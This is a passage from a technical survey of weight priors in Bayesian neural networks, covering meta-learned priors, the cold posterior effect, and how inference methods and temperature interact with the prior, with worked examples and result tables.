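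So the prior's scale clearly matters for an adapter's uncertainty, even when the prior's centre and shape stay fixed. The experiment did not include a covariance learned from pretraining. The estimate also became less reliable for larger adapters. In theory, the best precision for $U$ and $V$ should fall as $1/\sqrt r$, but in tests with $r$ from 4 to 64 it fell roughly as $1/r$. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the linear approximation they use for predictions. Fitting a temperature on held-out data removed the resulting loss.

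## Learning one prior from many related tasks

A single pretrained network provides one good setting of the weights but little information about how much good weights vary from task to task, so its posterior needed rescaling before it could serve as a prior. Data from several related tasks can be used to estimate this variation directly.

In a hierarchical model, each task $j$ has its own weights $w_j$, which come from a prior that all the tasks share:

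$$w_j\sim p(w\mid\psi),\qquad D_j\sim p(D\mid w_j)$$

The parameters $\psi$, such as the means and covariances of a Gaussian, are the only link between tasks. One fits them by making all the datasets together as probable as possible:

$$\hat\psi=\arg\max_\psi\sum_j\log\int p(D_j\mid w)\,p(w\mid\psi)\,dw$$

A new task then starts from the prior $p(w\mid\hat\psi)$. This is empirical Bayes across tasks. Because $\hat\psi$ is chosen without the new task's data, those data are used only once, to update the prior. Researchers call this kind of learning across tasks meta-learning.

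### Joint fitting and trained weights

The deep weight prior and its relatives fit a density to trained weights as if they were exact, although each is only an estimate. If the right weight varies between tasks with variance 0.25, and each task has two observations with noise of variance 1, the task averages have variance $0.25+0.5=0.75$. A density fitted to these averages therefore has three times the correct variance. The hierarchical objective averages over the possible weights of each task, so with enough tasks it separates the 0.5 due to noise and recovers 0.25.

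Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, averaging separately trained networks blurs their features together. Joint fitting may also help with this problem. If the shared prior slightly favours one order, the posterior for every task shifts towards that order, which in turn sharpens the prior.

The price is computation. Training needs an approximate posterior for every task, and it needs a new one each time the prior changes.

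### Early methods and the danger of too few tasks

Ravi and Beatson (2019), in *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning*, learned a prior that a few steps of variational inference can turn into a good posterior for a new task. They reported good uncertainty estimates on few-shot learning and on bandit problems, where an agent learns by trying out actions.

With few tasks, the shared prior can overfit. Suppose two training tasks have weights of 1.0 and 1.2, both known exactly. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 1.1 and variance 0.01. If the right weight for a new task is 2, then 20 observations with mean 2 and unit noise move the estimate only to 1.25. The plain $N(0,1)$ prior would give 1.90.

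Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, guard against this with a hyper-prior, a distribution over the prior's own parameters. They derive a PAC-Bayes bound on the expected error on new tasks. It contains a penalty for moving away from the hyper-prior, and with their usual settings the penalty has the weight

$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac1m\right)$$

for $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each. With 20 examples per task, this is 0.21 for five tasks and 0.0105 for a hundred, so the prior becomes freer as evidence about the tasks accumulates. Each prior in this method treats the weights as independent but gives every weight its own mean and variance. The method keeps several such priors and averages over them.

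In five families of regression tasks, the learned priors beat a zero-mean isotropic Gaussian prior on both error and calibration. Calibration error here measures how far the coverage of the predicted intervals is from what it should be:

| Task family | Error, isotropic | Error, learned | Calibration error, isotropic | Calibration error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated functions | 0.327 | 0.195 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
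| Laser calibration | 0.529 | 0.372 | 0.085 | 0.027 |
| Patients' coma scores | 2.664 | 1.561 | 0.277 | 0.267 |
| Patients' red blood cell share | 3.938 | 2.405 | 0.307 | 0.302 |
| Temperature sensors | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.179 | 0.067 |

Calibration improves greatly on the laser and sensor data, where the tasks are very similar, and negligibly on the patient data. On handwritten letters, with 30 alphabets for training, the learned prior raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 88.5%, though the higher figure had a standard deviation of 9 points.

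Rothfuss and colleagues' most direct test of whether a hyper-prior reduces overfitting used Gaussian processes. Without a hyper-prior, the models had much lower errors on the training tasks than on new ones, especially with fewer than 100 tasks. Adding one almost eliminated this gap. The result supports the principle, but the experiment didn't test the penalty on network weights.

### The Bayesian neural network process

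Rochussen and Fortuin drop the hyper-prior and make inference fast enough to learn a richer prior from thousands of datasets. Their model, the Bayesian neural network process (BNNP), borrows from neural processes, which Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Neural Processes*. A neural process is a network trained on many tasks to turn a set of labelled examples directly into predictions for new inputs. Its prior is implicit in the trained network, so nobody can inspect it or use it with another inference method. The BNNP keeps the speed of a neural process but has an explicit Gaussian prior over weights.

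#### Pseudo-observations

Inference would be easy if we knew the correct output of every unit for every training example. Each layer would then be an ordinary linear regression, for which a Gaussian prior gives an exact Gaussian posterior. The labels supply those outputs for the last layer. For each earlier layer, the BNNP has a small inference network that takes an example $(x_n,y_n)$ and returns an estimate of each unit's output, called a pseudo-observation, and a noise variance for that estimate.

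For one unit, let the prior on its incoming weights be $N(\mu,\Sigma)$. Let $\Phi$ hold the layer's inputs, with one row per example, let $y$ hold the pseudo-observations, and let $\Lambda$ be a diagonal matrix with one over each noise variance. The posterior is $N(m,S)$ with

$$S^{-1}=\Sigma^{-1}+\Phi^\top\Lambda\Phi,\qquad m=S\big(\Sigma^{-1}\mu+\Phi^\top\Lambda y\big)$$

Take a unit with a single incoming weight and the prior $N(0.5,\,0.25)$, which has precision 4. One example has input 1 and pseudo-observation 2 with noise variance 0.5. Another has input 2 and pseudo-observation 3 with noise variance 2. Then

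$$S^{-1}=4+1^2\cdot2+2^2\cdot0.5=8,\qquad m=\frac{4\cdot0.5+1\cdot2\cdot2+2\cdot0.5\cdot3}{8}=1.125$$

The weight's posterior is $N(1.125,\,0.125)$. If the inference network had assigned the second example a noise variance of 200, that example would have had almost no effect, and the posterior would have been about $N(1.00,\,0.17)$. The inference network can therefore control which examples inform which layer.

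The algorithm draws weights for the first layer from this posterior, passes the examples through that layer, and uses its outputs as inputs to the regression for the next layer. Since each layer's posterior depends on the weights drawn for earlier layers, the approximation includes correlations between layers.

An earlier version of the idea, in *Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning* (Ashman, Rochussen and Weller, 2023), had to process a whole dataset at once. The BNNP can process it in batches, using the posterior from one batch as the prior for the next, with exactly the same final result as processing it all at once.

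#### The training objective

During training, Rochussen and Fortuin split each dataset into context examples $D_c$, which the model conditions on, and target examples with inputs $X_t$ and labels $Y_t$, which it has to predict. They adjust the prior and the inference networks together to maximise the average over tasks of

$$\log q(Y_t\mid D_c,X_t)+\mathcal L(D_c)$$

The first term is the log predictive density of the held-out labels under the approximate posterior $q$. The second is the usual variational objective on the context examples. With unlimited tasks, the sum rewards accurate posteriors, a prior that matches the process generating the datasets, and good predictions.

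Neither term worked well alone. Training on functions with jumps using only the variational objective tended to get stuck near the behaviour of the standard prior it started from. When only the predictive term was used, the learned priors were poor or training broke down numerically.

### How close the approximate posterior comes

To test inference separately from prior learning, Rochussen and Fortuin drew a dataset of 24 points from a network with a known prior and two hidden layers of 20 units. They estimated the log probability of the data, $\log p(D)$, using ten million draws from the prior. Subtracting a method's variational bound from this estimate gives the divergence of its approximate posterior from the true one.

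The BNNP approximated the true posterior well. As the assumed observation noise shrank, mean-field inference got much worse, and so did Gaussian approximations that modelled progressively more of the correlations between weights. Even a Gaussian with a full covariance over all the weights did very badly, so modelling correlations between layers is not enough. Rochussen and Fortuin suggest that the pseudo-observations help by picking out one of the many equivalent orderings of the hidden units.

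A loose bound can favour the wrong model. With the simpler approximations, the bound was highest at noise levels well above the true value of 0.1. Maximising such a bound to learn a prior could likewise select the wrong prior. However, the test used only one small dataset and a network with at most a few hundred weights.

### What a learned Gaussian prior can represent

Rochussen and Fortuin then learned priors from 100,000 datasets each of sawtooth waves, functions that jump between −1 and 1, and simulated heartbeats. Functions drawn from the learned priors looked almost the same as the real ones. They also treated each MNIST image as a dataset that maps pixel positions to brightness, and many draws from the resulting prior were recognisable digits.

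All the weights had Gaussian priors, with correlations only between weights entering the same unit, so a prior can produce jumps without heavy-tailed weights. The result that jumps need infinite variance in very wide networks applied to independent weights centred on zero. A finite network can have learned means that put steep units where they are needed.

Rochussen and Fortuin made these comparisons by eye, after some tuning. The choice of activation function helped quite a bit, and for the functions with jumps, they reweighted parts of the objective to get better-looking samples.

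### Whether inference still matters under a good prior

If poor priors cause most of the trouble in Bayesian deep learning, a good prior should make the choice of inference method less important. Rochussen and Fortuin tested this with smooth random functions, jumping functions, sawtooth waves and rainfall over central Europe. For each, they learned a prior with the BNNP and compared it with a standard zero-mean Gaussian whose variance was inversely proportional to layer width. They ran six inference methods with both priors on 16 test datasets:

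- SWAG, the Gaussian fitted to training snapshots
- mean-field variational inference
- a variational method with its own pseudo-observations at a limited set of inputs
- the BNNP's inference, retrained on each test dataset with the prior fixed
- Langevin dynamics
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The learned prior almost always improved both the predictive density and the average absolute error. But the inference methods still gave considerably different results under the same learned prior. They would have agreed if inference were exact, so the accuracy of inference still matters even with a good prior.

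The ranking of the methods is less certain. The BNNP's inference helped shape the learned priors, which may favour the BNNP in the comparison. The sampling runs were also fairly short, with 90 retained draws per dataset for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the simulated tasks.

The rainfall test used roughly 7,300 maps as tasks, taken at 12-hour intervals from 2010 to 2019, with location and air temperature as inputs. In the test maps, the model had to predict rainfall in Switzerland without any measurements from there. Draws from the standard prior included negative rainfall and followed the temperature pattern of the Alps too closely, while draws from the learned prior looked much more like real weather. The learned prior benefited from a lot of local knowledge that the standard prior lacked, because its training maps included Switzerland and most test maps had training maps from 12 hours earlier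 and later. Supplying such knowledge is the purpose of a learned prior, but the test does not show how well the prior would work in an unfamiliar region.

### Restricting the prior when tasks are few

A BNNP prior has a mean for every weight and a covariance for every pair of weights entering the same unit. For a network with seven inputs and three hidden layers of 64 units, the prior has about 279,000 of these numbers, not counting biases. Learning them all from a few datasets risks the overfitting described above.

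Rochussen and Fortuin address this problem by learning the prior for only some of the weights, starting from the first layer, and keeping the standard Gaussian for the rest. In the earlier example with training weights of 1.0 and 1.2, keeping $N(0,1)$ would have let the weight reach the value that suits the new task. In a network, the early layers can carry over shared features while the later layers combine them differently. An ordinary neural process cannot limit the learned prior to some of the weights, because the same parameters encode the prior and perform inference.

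They tried this on two problems, varying the learned share of the prior from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points:

| | Abalone age | Cell development |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 2 (males and females) | 10 cell clusters |
| Examples per training task | 1,307 and 1,528 | 9 to 373 |
| Test task | 1,342 infants, 25% labelled | 329 cells, 20% labelled |
| Best share of prior to learn | 80% | 50% |

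On both datasets, the partly learned prior gave a higher predictive density than a fully learned prior, three neural processes, and standard priors with two variational methods. The fully learned prior and the neural processes clearly overfitted on the abalone data. The share is a percentage of individual weights, so it can end partway through a layer. In the cell network, 50% covers almost exactly the first two of five weight layers. In the abalone network, 80% covers the first two of four weight layers and about three fifths of the third.

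Each problem had only one test task, and the best share was the one that did best on that task. In practice one would have to choose the share beforehand, and two training tasks give little basis for choosing it. The results are good evidence that restricting the prior can help, but weaker evidence of how much.

All of these predicting networks were fully connected. The inference networks for the digits used attention, and Rochussen and Fortuin also describe a predicting network with attention but did not test it. None of these experiments tested priors over convolutional kernels. In principle, the same regression update applies to a convolution, since each output is a linear function of a patch. But a unit fed by 64 channels through 3×3 kernels has 576 incoming weights, nine times as many as a fully connected unit with 64 inputs, so inverting its covariance matrix takes about 729 times as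 much work.

### One Gaussian or a mixture

If the tasks fall into distinct groups, a single Gaussian may seem a poor choice of prior. Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, use a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each group. They also simplify the network by linearising it around a learned setting $\theta_0$, so that its output is

$$f(x)\approx J(\theta_0,x)\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

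where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The output is now linear in the weights, so a Gaussian prior on $\theta-\theta_0$ gives a Gaussian process, and both the posterior and the probability of a dataset have exact formulas. To keep the prior covariance manageable, they let it vary only along the directions in weight space that affect predictions most, ten of them in the small networks.

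The main test mixed sine waves with straight lines. Given five labelled points from a new function, the mean squared error was 0.0454 with a single Gaussian and 0.0024 with a mixture of two. With ten points the errors were closer, at 0.0027 and 0.0012, as one would expect once the type of function can be identified from the data alone.

Rochussen and Fortuin reply that their results suggest a mixture is unnecessary, because a single Gaussian over the weights produced both functions with jumps and several kinds of digit. Linearisation explains most of the disagreement. Suppose a unit computes $\tanh(10w)$ with $w\sim N(0,1)$. In 88% of draws the output is below −0.9 or above 0.9, so one Gaussian weight produces two clear groups of outputs. Linearised around $w=0$, the unit computes $10w$, which has a single peak at zero. A linearised network therefore needs a mixture to represent separate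 groups, which a nonlinear network can often represent with a single Gaussian.

A single Gaussian can represent the groups, but it is not necessarily the best choice. Neither team compared it with a mixture in the same nonlinear network. The mixture has a practical advantage in Park and colleagues' method, which computes how probable the labelled points are under each component and conditions only the component that fits them best. The same calculation detects unfamiliar tasks. With five points, it separated quadratic curves from sines and lines with an AUROC of 0.994, while two neural processes scored 0.51 and 0.52.

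Their method also worked well with few tasks. After training on only ten sine functions, it had an error of 0.020 with five labelled points, compared with 1.98 and 2.52 for the same two neural processes. The restriction to ten directions may have helped, much as fixing part of the prior helped the BNNP. So far the method works only for regression.

### Inferring the prior from sibling datasets

All of these methods fix the prior once training across tasks ends. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) let it change with each use. They train a transformer to read several datasets drawn from the same prior as the target task, followed by the target task's labelled examples, and then to predict the next label. Replacing the related datasets with others changes the effective prior without retraining.

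Most of the tests used simulated linear and logistic regression with eight inputs and 20 siblings with 50 examples each, so the unknown weights were those of a small regression, not a neural network. In these tests the transformer's predictions closely matched those of hierarchical MCMC, which was given the correct form of the model, and took far less time to compute. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the siblings, the transformer's predictions stayed much closer to those of a model that used the correct prior than to those of one that treated every example as coming from the target task, so the transformer was not simply pooling all the data.

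It generalised to priors somewhat different from those it was trained on. After training on Student-t priors with about 20 degrees of freedom, it still predicted well with 2.7, but not with 1 or fewer, where the distribution has no mean. Hierarchical MCMC with the same mistaken assumptions failed in nearly the same cases.

Results on real temperature records were mixed. Each target dataset was paired with two related datasets from the same region at other times. When the training data covered all of 2019, using the related datasets lowered the NLL on 2020 data from −2.00 to −2.31 (NLL can be negative for continuous quantities). When the model was trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half, using them raised the NLL from −0.39 to 7.13 and the squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. This failure did not show up on validation data from the end of the training period, where the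 related datasets improved the NLL from −1.28 to −2.06.

Adding the siblings raised NLL much less in a variant that ignored their order, from −0.58 to −0.20. So part of the failure probably came from patterns in the order of the datasets that no longer held in the later months. The usefulness of a prior learned across tasks depends on how closely the next task resembles them, and testing on held-out data from the same period may not show when that resemblance is about to end.

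## How the inference method and temperature change the effect of a prior

Two priors that would lead to different predictions under exact inference can give similar predictions under a crude approximation to the posterior. The cold posterior effect, where predictions improve at temperatures below 1, is a sign that at least one of the prior, the likelihood and the inference is wrong, because $T=1$ would give the best predictions on average if all three were correct.

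Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew the field's attention to the effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They used stochastic-gradient MCMC with the prior $N(0,1)$ on every weight, both for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and for a text network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. At $T=1$, averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave worse results than one network from ordinary training. ResNet20 improved a lot once $T$ fell below 0.1, and it still beat ordinary training at $T=0.0001$. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

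Cooling the posterior to $T=0.1$ is equivalent to including every training example ten times and, for a Gaussian prior, dividing the prior variance by ten. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had done something similar, in one case because of a coding mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T=1$.

### The case against the Gaussian prior

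Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the effect. Networks drawn from it gave nearly all CIFAR-10 images the same few labels, as with the LeNet5 draws described earlier. The effect also grew as they made fully connected networks deeper or wider, which is consistent with the prior's side effects building up with size. But it persisted at every prior variance they tried. Smaller training sets, which should make the prior matter more, gave mixed results. With few images, the Bayesian ResNet20 at $T=1$ held up better than a MAP estimate under the same prior, but the Bayesian text network deteriorated faster than its MAP estimate.

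The best evidence for this explanation is that Fortuin and colleagues' heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, however, those priors weakened the effect mainly by making predictions at low temperatures worse. The correlated prior improved those predictions in ResNet20, which strengthened the effect. The size of the effect is therefore a poor way to rank priors.

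### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the cold posterior effect to the likelihood rather than the prior. The usual likelihood treats each label as a single draw from the network's class probabilities, but people who build image datasets tend to leave out ambiguous pictures.

Suppose a picture enters a dataset only if five people independently give it the same label, and each would call it a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2. If all five agree, the label is "cat" with probability

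$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.8^5+0.2^5}\approx0.999$$

A label in this dataset is much more reliable than one person's opinion, and raising the likelihood to the fifth power roughly accounts for that. This is a reason to cool the likelihood, but not to sharpen the prior as well.

*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation can explain only part of the cold posterior effect. Several causes may also act together, and *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) considers three.

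### Data augmentation

Augmentation is a more likely explanation for CIFAR-10. The network trains on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, but the likelihood still counts each picture once. If the copies carry extra information, the posterior at $T=1$ is too wide. One of the earlier papers on Wenzel and colleagues' list counted its data five times, which corresponds to $T=0.2$, for roughly this reason.

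When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) reran the original inference code without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Fortuin and colleagues likewise found that the effect almost vanished in ResNet20. In their experiments, augmentation helped a lot at low temperatures but not at $T=1$.

Wenzel and colleagues had tried something similar by modifying ResNet20 to have a proper likelihood. They concluded that the effect remained but called the experiment slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues judged from the same results that performance at $T=1$ was near optimal.

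Data augmentation can't be the only cause of the effect. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nabarro and others in which it persisted even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation. The effect also appeared on the film reviews, where the text network already had a proper likelihood.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a very large budget

The remaining possible cause is an inaccurate sampler. Wenzel and colleagues tested theirs on artificial data generated from the prior, where $T=1$ should be best, using networks with ten units per hidden layer. It agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and both performed best at $T=1$. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. These checks are reassuring, but agreement on such small networks is limited evidence that the sampler is accurate on ResNet20.

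Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on full-sized networks. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion using gradients from the whole training set. It then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors in the simulation. With unlimited time, its samples would come from the exact posterior.

Sampling the CIFAR-10 posterior took Izmailov et al. (2021) as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They set the length of each simulated path to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation, because they expected the prior to determine the scale of the posterior in large networks. With a prior variance of 1/5 and steps of $10^{-5}$, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through the training data. They ran three chains on 512 of Google's TPU processors and kept 240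 samples from each chain.

At $T=1$ and without augmentation, HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. The table also gives the share of test images on which each method chose the same label as HMC. For HMC itself, this share is the agreement between one chain and the other two.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | Accuracy (%) | Same label as HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 |
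| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, cyclical steps | 89.63 | 92.67 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49 | 91.52 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 | 88.75 |
| Ordinary training | 83.44 | 85.48 |

Mean-field predictions differed more from HMC than those of any other approximate Bayesian method tested, and more than those of the ensemble.

The HMC results leave some questions open. On CIFAR-10, 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1, a looser threshold than the 1.01 mentioned earlier, and some individual weights had very large $\hat R$ values. When Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature on the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL, although cooling helped on corrupted images. The film-review result contradicts Wenzel and colleagues, and augmentation cannot explain the disagreement. Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1 instead of 1/40 and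 a different sampler, and they averaged only seven networks. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

#### Comparing priors under HMC

Izmailov and colleagues also used HMC on the film reviews to compare three priors: a Gaussian, a mixture of two zero-centred Gaussians with different variances, and a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian.

| Prior, film reviews | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
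|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6 | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 86.3 | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 86.9 | 0.304 | 0.024 |

The logistic prior performed slightly better, but each row comes from 80 samples of a single chain, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

The scale of the Gaussian prior made little difference either, unless it was very small. One explanation they offer is that a wide prior favours very confident networks, and the training data don't correct this because the networks can fit the data perfectly. The average of the networks' predictions can still be sensible. If half the sampled networks give a label a probability near 1 and the other half near 0, the average is about 0.5.

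They conclude that architecture matters much more than the prior over weights. Their results support this for priors that treat weights as independent, the only kind they tested. A correlated prior could behave differently, although Fortuin and colleagues' small gain at $T=1$ suggests the difference might not be large.

### Why mean-field inference benefits from cooling

HMC takes too much compute for most practitioners, and many use mean-field inference instead. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that mean-field inference alone can produce a cold posterior effect, even when the prior and likelihood are both correct.

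Their theory concerns linear regression, and two weights are enough to see how it works. Give each weight the prior $N(0,1.9)$, and suppose the two inputs in every training example are equal in size and opposite in sign. The output then depends only on the difference $w_1-w_2$. Suppose the data reduce the variance of this difference from 3.8 to 0.2. The sum $w_1+w_2$ keeps its prior variance of 3.8, and the posterior covariance is

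$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each weight has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best mean-field approximation has the correct means, but its variance for weight $p$ is

$$d_p=\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{pp}}=1-0.9^2=0.19$$

This is how much the weight could vary if the other weight were fixed, and it is only 0.19 of the true marginal variance. The effect on predictions depends on the input:

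| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Either weight | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 |

Predictions for inputs like the training inputs depend on the difference between the two weights, and mean-field inference gives them almost twice the correct variance. Cooling multiplies the variance by $T$ without moving the means, so $T\approx0.53$ makes these predictions correct. For an unfamiliar input whose prediction depends on the sum of the weights, mean-field inference gives a tenth of the correct variance, and cooling reduces it further.

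Odgers and colleagues prove that with an isotropic Gaussian prior, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact value. The overestimate can be very large in high dimensions. Suppose each weight has prior variance 1, and all the inputs lie along the line where every coordinate is equal. If the data reduce the variance along this line to 0.01, the mean-field variance there is 0.02 with two weights but 0.91 with 1,024. The temperature that corrects the overestimate falls from about 0.5 to 0.011. In their simulation with 1,024 weights, the mean-field predictions at $T=1$ were almost the same as the prior's, and much worse than those of a MAP estimate, which includes no uncertainty about the weights.

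For models linear in 500 fixed features, tested on real regression datasets, the temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. The evidence from neural networks is still preliminary. Trained on the same data, a network with 512-unit layers had much wider mean-field intervals than one with 16-unit layers.

This mechanism cannot explain the effect Wenzel and colleagues found, because they used MCMC. The name "cold posterior effect" probably covers several different problems.

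### What happens to a correlated prior

The same formula shows how mean-field inference changes a correlated prior even before any data arrive, when the posterior is the prior. For the correlated prior that Fortuin and colleagues placed on 3×3 kernels, the best mean-field approximation reduces the central weight's variance from 1 to about 0.66. It also removes every correlation, so kernels sampled from it look like noise, as they would under an independent prior.

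A correlated prior can still improve the posterior means under a mean-field approximation. If two weights have prior mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the first is observed once with value 2 and noise variance 1, the posterior means are 1.0 and 0.9. The mean-field approximation reproduces both exactly, whereas an independent prior would have left the second mean at 0.

But if there are enough data to determine the means well under any prior, the prior would mainly affect the shape of the uncertainty, which mean-field inference discards.

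Fortuin and colleagues repeated their ResNet20 experiment with mean-field inference, training on augmented CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 epochs and running each setting five times. All the priors performed similarly, and far worse than with MCMC on every measure except calibration. Results were especially bad with the standard objective. Fortuin and colleagues suspect that the mean-field posterior is too restricted to reflect differences between priors.

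Their way of cooling may have contributed to the priors looking alike. They multiplied the divergence from the prior by a factor $\lambda$ below 1, which weakens the prior just as cooling only the likelihood does. Differences between priors should therefore shrink even if the approximating family can represent the posterior exactly. This does not explain why the priors also looked alike at $\lambda=1$.

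### Redundant weights and their correlations

Surplus weights tend to keep their prior spread, which Kobialka and colleagues call prior conformity, and this makes correlations between weights even more important. Suppose 100 weights have independent $N(0,1)$ priors and only their sum affects the output. If the data reduce the variance of the sum to 0.01, each weight still has a variance of 0.99, so a histogram of any one weight would look as if the network had learned nothing. The information from the data is in the slight negative correlations, about −0.01 for every pair.

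Mean-field inference can't represent those correlations, so it can only reduce the variance of the sum by reducing the variance of every weight. It gives each weight a variance of 0.0099, which is a hundred times too small, but the sum still has a variance of 0.99, which is about a hundred times too large.

Kobialka and colleagues looked for this pattern in real networks, using up to ten million posterior samples from thousands of chains. Weights in the middle layers closely followed their Gaussian priors, while weights in the first and last layers often had distributions with several peaks or tightly concentrated ones. The larger networks still had complex correlations between weights, and there was no sign that they were unaffected by the data.

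These experiments used isotropic priors, but part of the reasoning also applies to structured ones. Once the data have determined some combinations of weights, the others follow the prior's conditional distribution given those values. Accurate sampling would therefore preserve a structured prior's patterns in the undetermined combinations, even with a lot of data. Whether this improves predictions depends on whether those combinations affect the outputs for new inputs.

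### Seven inference methods and four priors

Cheng and colleagues tested how much the prior matters under methods that practitioners can afford. They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using small convolutional networks for the first two and ResNet18 for the third. Temperatures ranged from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They left out augmentation so that it could not cause a cold posterior effect. The seven inference methods were:

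- Bayes by Backprop and IVON, two ways of fitting a mean-field posterior
- a Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix and treats the network as linear around the MAP estimate
- Stein variational gradient descent and Wasserstein gradient descent, which train a group of networks together, drawing each towards high posterior density while pushing their weights apart
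- a function-space version of each of these two, which pushes the networks' predictions apart instead of their weights

For each combination of method, prior, dataset and temperature, the experiments used the learning rate and batch size that gave the best validation accuracy, and the results were then averaged over three runs.

The choice of prior made little difference. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped across the whole temperature range, even though a Cauchy distribution has far heavier tails than a Gaussian. The other scores also differed little between priors. In a few cases, such as Wasserstein gradient descent on FashionMNIST, the priors gave somewhat different results, but these differences were much smaller than those between inference methods.

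Results depended heavily on the inference method. Both mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had good NLL but poor calibration, and its response to cooling varied. Ensembles often matched or beat ordinary training. Temperature hardly affected the ensembles that push their members' weights apart, and it affected the function-space versions slightly.

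Cheng and colleagues suggest that the variance problem Odgers and colleagues identified might also affect the Laplace approximation. The algebra supports this, because inverting only the diagonal of the curvature matrix gives variances of $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{pp}$, the same formula as in the mean-field approximation. For a Gaussian posterior, the diagonal Laplace and mean-field approximations are identical.

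They advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, tune the temperature second and choose among simple prior families last. That seems right for the priors they tested, but they caution that it doesn't make priors unimportant. All four families treat weights as independent, and the experiments included no correlated, learned or functional prior. Each prior's settings were fixed, so a better scale might have helped any of them. The tuning budget was small. Choosing settings by accuracy may also have hurt the uncertainty scores, and they attribute a spike in the Laplace approximation's NLL and calibration error to this.

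Adding a correlated prior to the same experiment might not have revealed much either. Three of the seven methods cannot represent posterior correlations between weights, so with those methods any benefit could have appeared only in the posterior means. A fair test of a structured prior therefore needs an inference method that can preserve the prior's structure.

### Priors in Bayesian Q-learning

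In reinforcement learning, the choice between simple prior families mattered more. Van der Vaart and colleagues studied Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total future reward of each action. The network learns by comparing each prediction with the reward received plus its prediction for the next step. Their agent sampled networks with ten parallel MCMC chains and explored by following one sampled network at a time.

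In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, lower temperatures consistently gave reinforcement-learning agents higher rewards, even in Breakout, the game on which the agent had been tuned at $T=1$. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of MAP estimates also beat the ordinary posterior. These results are surprising because cooling can make an agent underestimate its uncertainty, and such an agent may never try the best action. Data augmentation cannot explain them, because the experiments didn't use it.

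The weights of trained agents had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them much better. Switching from a Gaussian to a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation raised rewards significantly at $T=1$. A prior learned from agents trained on other tasks raised rewards further and nearly closed the gap between $T=1$ and $T=0$ in three games. At $T=0$, which amounts to MAP estimation, the choice of prior had little effect. The better priors therefore helped because the agent was averaging over a posterior, even though they treated the weights as independent. Some of the learned prior's advantage could come from its scale, which was not matched to that of the other priors.

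Van der Vaart and colleagues also tested the usual Gaussian likelihood, which assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve. Statistical tests rejected this assumption in every environment they examined. They then fitted a likelihood to the errors of a fully trained agent in each game. With this likelihood and the learned prior, the cold posterior effect reversed, and $T=1$ beat $T=0$ in every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But rewards were much lower than with the learned prior and the Gaussian likelihood. The fitted likelihood had a sharp peak, which probably made training harder.

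## Making predictions robust to changed inputs

Under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the choice of simple prior made little difference on ordinary test data. The prior can matter much more when test inputs differ from the training inputs, because predictions may then depend on weights that the training data did not constrain.

Test inputs can differ from the training data in several ways. A corruption, such as noise or blur, degrades images like those in the training set without changing their labels. A new domain has the same classes, but its images come from another source. For example, SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, is a new domain for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the same photographs belong to classes absent from the training data, so every label it can give is wrong and its predictions should be uncertain.

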